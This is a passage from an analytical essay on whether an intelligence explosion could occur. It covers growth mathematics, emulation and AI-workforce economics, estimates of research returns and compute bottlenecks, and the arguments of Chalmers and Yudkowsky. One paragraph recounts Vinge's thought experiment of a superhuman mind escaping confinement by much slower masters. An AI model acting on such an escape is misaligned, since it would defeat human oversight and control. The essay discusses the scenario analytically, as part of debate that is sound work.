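4. If they do fit, the gain from each step can be small, or even shrink, as long as the gains together grow past every limit.

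Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, ability rises from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. But the generation time shrinks only as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, so there is no singularity. In another, the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ while the generation time falls very slightly faster than that, and ability reaches infinity on a definite date.

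Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, its growth would be super-exponential, but the measure would not reach infinity on any date.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. To see how a lower limit affects the doubling argument, suppose that no new generation of computers can be developed in less than a month, however fast its designers think.

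| Doubling | Length with no limit | Length with a one-month limit | Month in which it ends, with the limit | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 23 days | 1 month | 47.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1 month | 51.5 | 1,024 |
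| 18 | 8 minutes | 1 month | 59.5 | 262,144 |

The first five doublings are the same with or without the limit. Without it, speed would become infinite at month 48, but with it the researchers are only 64 times as fast by then as at the start. After that, growth is a steady exponential that multiplies speed by 4,096 every year. If the limit were a year, speed would only double annually.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases:

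- At first, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
- Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off.

The speed of the third phase depends on which loop drives it. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips takes decades, finding better ways to train a model takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. The shortest loops are the least promising, because each improves only a small part of the system and probably runs out of improvements soon.

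A Singularity in the looser sense of change too fast to predict is still possible. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would produce ten years of AI progress every year. The mathematics mainly shows that unlimited results can't be inferred from a curve that goes to infinity.

### What speed does for a mind

Even infinite speed might achieve less than the word "explosion" suggests. Hutter imagines a virtual world of human-level minds whose computing power keeps increasing. If the extra power sped up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see out into the real world, where biological people would appear to slow down and almost stop.

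Biological people would see the virtual world speed up. For a while, they could record events there and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their equipment could not keep up, and they could measure only rough statistics. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very efficient virtual society might too. He concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, and that possibly nobody would experience an intelligence explosion.

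The outside perspective matters more for the human-thought view, because a Singularity is a change in human affairs as people living through it experience them. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He was describing a scientific community a hundred times as large, but one that worked a hundred times as fast would have much the same effect. Members of this faster community could have ordinary ability and feel that they were working at an ordinary pace.

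Everything can speed up together only in a virtual world. Minds that work with real cells or chips would speed up while their surroundings did not, and Hutter treats this case separately. A faster mind gets fewer observations for each hour of its own time, so it can think longer about each one. At a thousand times normal speed, waiting a day for a laboratory result would feel like waiting almost three years. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking about a fixed amount of information.

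Whether such a mind is more intelligent or only faster depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so greater speed alone never counts as greater intelligence, though he thinks the two would work well together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within Yudkowsky's four years. Hutter finds it harder to separate them, because many AI programs give better answers when they can do more computing. Under a deadline, extra speed can therefore make a program more capable.

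Chess programs have used faster computing to play better for decades. A post by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, reports that their ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. The post treats this linear return on exponential inputs as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Ord replies to this kind of argument that chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so a gain of 1,000 multiplies them by more than 300. Measured by those odds, the same progress is exponential. On either scale, speed helped a great deal, in a game where a program can search for good moves without waiting for the outside world.

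### The fast dog

The best-known argument against relying on speed is Vinge's remark that running a dog's mind faster would never give it a human insight. He made it while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman AI locked up. But in the same discussion, he asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of subjective time. Speed alone can therefore give a mind great power over slower ones.

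The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog could not beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Yudkowsky made a similar point about chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our genes but cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

These comparisons show that speed cannot replace every kind of ability, but they are weaker evidence against the human-thought view, which is about speeding up people. Humans produced most of science in a few hundred years, while a thousand years of dog life has produced none, so faster human-level minds would be repeating something that human minds have already done. The analogy would count against them only if a Singularity needs discoveries that no amount of human thought can reach, and the dog comparison doesn't establish whether such discoveries exist.

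Another of Vinge's worries applies directly to human-level minds. He guessed that a person sped up a million times would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and that any mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a million times normal speed, three thousand years pass in just over a day. This is a serious problem for one mind working alone forever, but a fast society could avoid it as humanity has, by bringing in newcomers who do not share their elders' habits.

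### Experiments that keep their own pace

The most practical objection is that thinking is only part of research. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on the blog The Technium, he supposed that a smarter-than-human AI appeared one day in 2045 and answered that "not much" would happen the next day. Kelly was criticising a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology.

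Kelly argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Getting more data takes experiments, which can't run faster than the cell's own metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Fast computer simulations don't remove the problem, because researchers have to check them against the real system, which runs at its own speed. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, but expected the physical world to limit how fast it could go. Kelly (2017) still listed the idea that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that he said had no evidence behind them.

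Kelly was objecting to claims about smarter minds, but his objection is even stronger against minds that are only faster, since they have no special talent for getting by with less data. It also applies to the doubling argument. If the factories that make new chips do not speed up along with the designers, factory time becomes the lower limit in the table above. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this by assuming that robots, sensors and tools improve at the same rate as chips. He says that if they lag behind, their progress should replace chip speed in the equation.

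*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, offers several ways round the problem. It first argues that people often fail to use the knowledge they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. These cases support the human-thought view quite well, because people of ordinary ability eventually made both discoveries, and more thinking might have produced them much sooner. But they don't show how many such opportunities remain now that millions of scientists are looking for them.

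The reply also proposes running experiments in parallel and making them smaller. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical samples at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. Running experiments in parallel would produce far more data each day, but it would not shorten an experiment whose result takes years to appear, since a thousand ten-year trials started together still take ten years. Making an experiment smaller can sometimes shorten it, as when a physicist drops a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of a weight from a tower.

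Choosing experiments better might save more. A researcher with a subjective year to plan each test could drop the redundant ones and design the rest to settle several questions at once. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. But this gain comes from greater ability, and the essay doesn't estimate how much of it an ordinary mind could get by thinking longer. The limit Hutter suspects on what thought can extract from fixed information would apply here too.

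Simulation is the most powerful of the replies where it works. Once researchers have checked a model against reality, they can run it millions of times faster than the process it describes and return to the laboratory only for cases the model does not cover. Engineers already do this when they design a bridge from known physics instead of building trial bridges. Biology is much harder to simulate. *Think Twice* reports that large computers in its day could simulate a few hundred atoms for a few microseconds, and it relies on future machines doing far better. Kelly's point about checking still applies to each new model, so simulation would speed up the use of knowledge more than the discovery of new facts.

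Faster minds would speed up work most when it can be tested by computation, like mathematics and much of software, and least when it has to wait for living things to grow. AI research is mostly of the first kind. An AI that found quicker ways to train and run its successor would shorten the next round of development without waiting for a factory to make new hardware, though each round would probably still take some minimum time.

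## Running human-level minds in large numbers

Engineers can both speed up and copy a mind that runs on a computer. Copying a program takes only as long as moving the data, so the number of workers could grow as fast as companies could buy computers. That could restart the acceleration that population growth once drove.

### Emulating a human brain

A mind copied by whole brain emulation would have exactly a human cognitive architecture. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes the steps required. Researchers would first preserve a brain, slice it very thinly and image the slices in enough detail to show the connections between neurons. Software would turn the images into a model of how each neuron and connection behaves. A computer would then run the model, linked to a real or simulated body.

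Researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as people can photocopy a book in a language they can't read, but they would need to know which details matter. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates that a human emulation needs about 10^18 calculations a second if modelling when neurons fire is enough. It needs about 10^22 if the electrical behaviour inside each neuron matters too, and 10^25 if the chemistry does. The fastest supercomputers passed the first figure in 2022.

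Brain scanning has improved a great deal. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, mapping the first roundworm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At the lower rate, a whole mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion.

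Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring map, which doesn't fully show how strong each connection is or how learning changes it. Biologists first mapped the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and by 2025 nobody had used the map to reproduce everything the living worm does. Human emulation therefore looks distant unless AI does much of the work, in which case AI workers will exist before emulated humans do.

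### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson worked out how emulations would affect economic growth in *The Age of Em* (2016). In an ordinary economy, investors can build more machines but not more people. A second machine for the same worker adds less than the first, so extra investment soon stops paying. If the workers are emulations, investors can build them too, so doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and extra investment keeps paying.

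How fast the economy grows then depends on how long it takes to produce new equipment equal to its own value. Suppose an emulation earns enough in two months, after electricity and other costs, to pay for the computer it runs on. If the owners spend all those earnings on more computers, the number of workers doubles within two months.

Hanson expects such an economy to double every month or so. He bases this on the size of the earlier jumps in growth and on an estimate that factories with plentiful labour could reproduce their own equipment in months rather than years. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most emulations would descend from a few hundred humans. Competition among the copies would push wages down to about the cost of running them.

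With fixed technology, this growth is exponential, not singular. But an economy that doubles every month becomes 4,096 times as large in a year, which would surely count as a Singularity for anyone living through it. Mines, power stations and building sites would have to keep up. Hanson's monthly figure is also much less certain than the argument that growth would speed up. Having so few originals might slow invention too, since new ideas depend on differences between people, according to the theory of the collective brain.

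### How much work AI copies could do

AI workers can be run without scanning a brain, and companies already own the computers to run them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers' work one company's computers could do. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of one. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

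Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as current systems, which do not yet match experts at every part of the job.

Progress would speed up by less than the increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In their simple model, the speed of progress rises only with the square root of labour, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by √30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many workers speeds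 it up by only about 2.8 times, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Together the two changes make progress 15 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden also asked what AI researchers expected, and settled on an initial speed-up of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32. After that, progress could keep accelerating or slow down again.

### The labour explosion

Which of these happens depends on Jones's equation, Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, λ the benefit of adding more and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose that A measures the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers a unit of computing power can run. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, then

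L = C × A

Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and growth is singular even with a fixed number of chips. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, the extra researchers can't make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and the growth rate falls.

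Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives examples that ignore duplicated work. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a month, the fifth takes less than five days. If r is 0.7, progress slows because each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

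The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from estimates for three fields of AI. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But Ord's version of the equation rules out a λ above 1. Halving both numbers lowers λ to 0.70 and leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months.

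Ord points out that the equation describes an increase in labour, not intelligence. The value of A could rise a millionfold while every copy remained exactly as able as the first. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also try to make themselves more intelligent. For the human-thought view, this is the clearest mathematical case that increasing the number of minds could be enough.

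### Estimates of the returns to research

Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For computer vision, they measured the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. To measure effort, they counted the different people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Eth and Davidson report their central estimates for five fields:

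| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The computer vision estimate has the best data but still ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data instead of computing power, and the other three fields mostly don't use deep learning.

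*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three fields the likely range includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research effort and results are very imperfect. For example, counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped.

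These figures describe a period when researchers had more computing power every year, and the labour explosion assumes that they get no more. Davidson and Houlden therefore start with the computer vision estimate and adjust it:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
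| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Nobody can look for ideas that work only on larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. Eth and Davidson's own estimate of r for fixed hardware is similar, at roughly 0.5 to 2.

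The median is only just above 1, and most of the adjustments are larger than that margin. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, for example, the result would be about 0.8. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five AI company employees. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which seems right. It shows that acceleration is plausible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

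Cunningham and colleagues put the return even closer to the threshold, at about 1. They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while total research effort also triples. Their measure of effort includes computing power, so labour alone would presumably achieve less. But they also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole process rises tenfold a year, which would roughly double the return. Researchers therefore do not yet know whether the true value is above or below 1.

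### Software, chip design and chip production

Better software is only one way to get more AI workers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which robots build more of them. The table gives the paper's rough estimates. The last column shows how far each loop could increase effective computing power, which counts gains in efficiency as well as in hardware.

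| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Changing factories and making the new chips: many months | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | a hundred-thousandfold |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories if raw materials don't run short, and better robot designs increase the return further. This is Hanson's argument with robots and AI in place of emulations. By contrast, twice as many researchers may not make twice as much progress on software, because a second team may find only what the first has already found.

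Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance of acceleration from the software and chip design loops together, and 90% from all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and conflict. If acceleration requires all three loops, it would begin at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s, because new factories take years to build, but it could later become extremely fast. So if the software loop fails, a Singularity driven by large numbers of human-level minds would be delayed but still possible.

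The software loop also has a delay, because the largest training runs take months. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. That would meet Ord's condition for singular growth, but only if companies could keep shortening the runs forever. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would limit progress.

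### A country of geniuses

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the best-known description of a large AI workforce in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

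Each copy would match or slightly exceed the best humans in any one subject, but no human has ever mastered most subjects at once. The country is therefore a borderline case for the human-thought view, because most of its advantage comes from speed and numbers but some comes from each copy's breadth.

Amodei does not expect such a country to transform the world within days. He lists five things that would still hold it back:

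- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Some fields, such as particle physics, lack data.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow the use of new technology.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

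He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics. He forecasts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal pace, even though the workforce would number in the millions and think at least ten times as fast as people. If he is right, limits outside the AI's own thinking would cancel most of the advantage of its speed and numbers, at least in biology.

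### Experiments also need computing power

AI research avoids many of these limits because its experiments run on computers. But computers are scarce, and the labour explosion assumes a fixed number of them, so AI researchers and their experiments would compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which only thinking drives progress will overstate the case for a singularity if experiments matter too.

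How serious this is depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding computing power can speed up research only to a certain maximum. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds a maximum of about 30 times for one plausible value, equivalent to a σ of 0.83. The table applies the same formula to other values of σ, giving researchers and computing power equal weight.

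| σ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A limit would rule out infinite growth, but a 30-fold speed-up could still bring a Singularity in the looser sense. A doubling would be much easier to cope with.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period while wages rose. If computing can easily replace staff, the companies should have bought far more computing power per employee. They did, and the paper's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

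The second version counts experiments instead of computing power, and assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

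The data can't settle which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, though the second version is supposed to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The first result is also uncertain, because σ fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way.

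Eth and Davidson reply that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Both inputs then grow together, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. This answers the objection only if experiments of a fixed size stay useful. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the efficiency gain goes into making each experiment bigger, and the number of experiments doesn't change.

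Researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if researchers can always work at a thousandth of full size, and never smaller, they gain a thousand times as many experiments once and then face the same limit. To keep accelerating, they would have to learn from ever smaller experiments.

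A large AI workforce could also waste less computing power. It could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to do. It could also move to work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. These all seem likely to help. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, expected to work only about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. But they were guessing about the effect of losing computing power, which may differ from the effect of gaining thousands of colleagues with no extra computing power.

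A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* questions how economists use the formula. The commenter imagines a company with today's computers but only one researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Applying the same formula there could lead to the conclusion that even billions of superintelligences could barely outpace Bob, which would be absurd because real AI companies already do far better. The formula gives a sensible limit only if labour and computing power start out roughly in balance. The commenter thinks that would be an astonishing coincidence, because computing power has grown much faster than staff. If labour is currently the scarcer input, the true limit is higher than the calculation suggests.

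Companies could test whether computing power limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. AI workers would make the first experiment cheaper, since a company could add a hundred of them to a team for a month without hiring anyone. If computing power is the limit, more AI workers would still speed up progress by helping to design and build chips, but the speedup would be delayed until factories could produce them.

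## Minds of a new kind

If a shortage of computing power limits what extra AI workers can achieve, developers could try to make each worker more capable instead. Defenders of the new-minds view think this change is essential, because no number of human-level minds, however fast, would have the same effect. They rely mainly on two arguments. Chalmers derives superintelligence from human-level AI in a few explicit steps, while Yudkowsky starts from how much human brains can do that ape brains cannot.

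### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

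1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timeline is cautious. Each line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the machines themselves may not want to build more capable successors.

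Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaves as a human does would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he relied less on evolution because intelligence may evolve so rarely that humans exist only through extraordinary luck. If so, the fact that it evolved once is little evidence of how hard it is to produce.

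Chalmers defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, so it involves minds more capable than ours by definition. If the Singularity is instead a period of unpredictable change, his argument shows at most that such minds would follow human-level AI. It doesn't show that the change couldn't begin before they existed.

Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because culture and rising IQ scores would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that this ignores the time involved. Scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would not put them as far beyond today's humans as today's humans are beyond mice. Economic and cultural growth is more powerful, but Chalmers saw little reason to expect it to produce so large a gap within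 centuries either.

### Why a better emulation is not a smarter mind

The second premise depends on whether people create the first AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. He expects the same of artificial evolution, in which programmers vary a population of AI systems and keep the best ones.

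Whole brain emulation is different because its goal is to reproduce a particular brain. A crude emulation of a chemist might forget things that the chemist remembers, and finer scans and more exact models of neurons would correct such errors. But even a perfect emulation would be no better at chemistry than the original.

On Chalmers's account, getting from emulation to AI+ takes a further step. Researchers might modify an emulated brain to make it more intelligent, or study emulations until they understood thinking well enough to design something better. Alternatively, human-level emulations running on fast hardware or in large clusters might find an extendible method much sooner than biological people could, and use it to create a more capable mind.

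An opponent could reply that humans are already as intelligent as any system can be, that there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or that people can create minds only up to their own level. Chalmers accepts that these claims might be true but finds none of them very plausible.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise needs the most support, because it covers the step from just above the human range of intelligence to far beyond it. If each AI system designs a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed percentage, AI will reach any given level of intelligence in a finite number of generations. Chalmers expects such gains because of the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

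The table shows what happens if the first gain is 10% and the thesis either holds or fails. Intelligence starts at 1.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before | Gain number *n* is 10% ÷ *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| Upper limit | none | 1.21 | none |

With constant gains, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains halve each generation, as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the total increase is only 21%. Growth in the last column has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. Ord showed that shrinking gains can still add up to singular growth if generation times fall fast enough, but that result has no practical use with gains like these.

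Chalmers thinks a 10% gain in ability would, if anything, lead to a further gain of more than 10%. His evidence is that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person's work led to nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that this example doesn't show what would happen after fifty rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

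The first objection is more serious. Chalmers can largely avoid the second because he also states the argument without mentioning intelligence. That version needs only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of that ability. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. An explosion in programming ability might therefore bring one in scientific ability, but not necessarily in wisdom or the ability to make peace.

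A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a "superteacher", who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, yet the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish an explosion. Chalmers suggests that the limits of pupils' brains would eventually cause diminishing returns, while a defender of Good's argument can say that AI design has no such fixed limit. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on it.

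### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks for evidence about diminishing returns in the one process known to have produced human intelligence. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Natural selection is a very inefficient designer. It works through random changes and cannot plan ahead, and its methods stayed much the same throughout human evolution.
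2. It did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.
3. Steady pressure from a poor designer therefore kept producing large gains in ability, with no sign of steeply diminishing returns.
4. Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved. An AI that redesigned itself would, so its progress should speed up.

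Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but evolution can change the size of an organ quite quickly. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in how the brain works, and that better designs did not require a hundredfold increase in size.

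He also asks why brains grew at all. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, brains grew, so better designs must have made further thinking more worthwhile. Economists know a similar effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps may lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

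This is good evidence against the idea that every small gain in ability takes an enormous increase in hardware, but weaker evidence about how an AI would improve. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time. If it did, later gains took more selection than the length of the intervals suggests, and returns may have diminished.

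Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that brains grew mainly because larger ones could learn more from other people. If so, culture could also explain why larger brains became more worthwhile. In discussions with Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested that humans made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge. AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from that gain, so they couldn't make it again. Yudkowsky has to show that changes in the individual brain account for much of the gap between apes and humans, and he can't do that from the fossil record alone.

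### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the general issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI does some thinking and uses the results to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which then does more thinking. He compares these returns to *k* in a fission reaction, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

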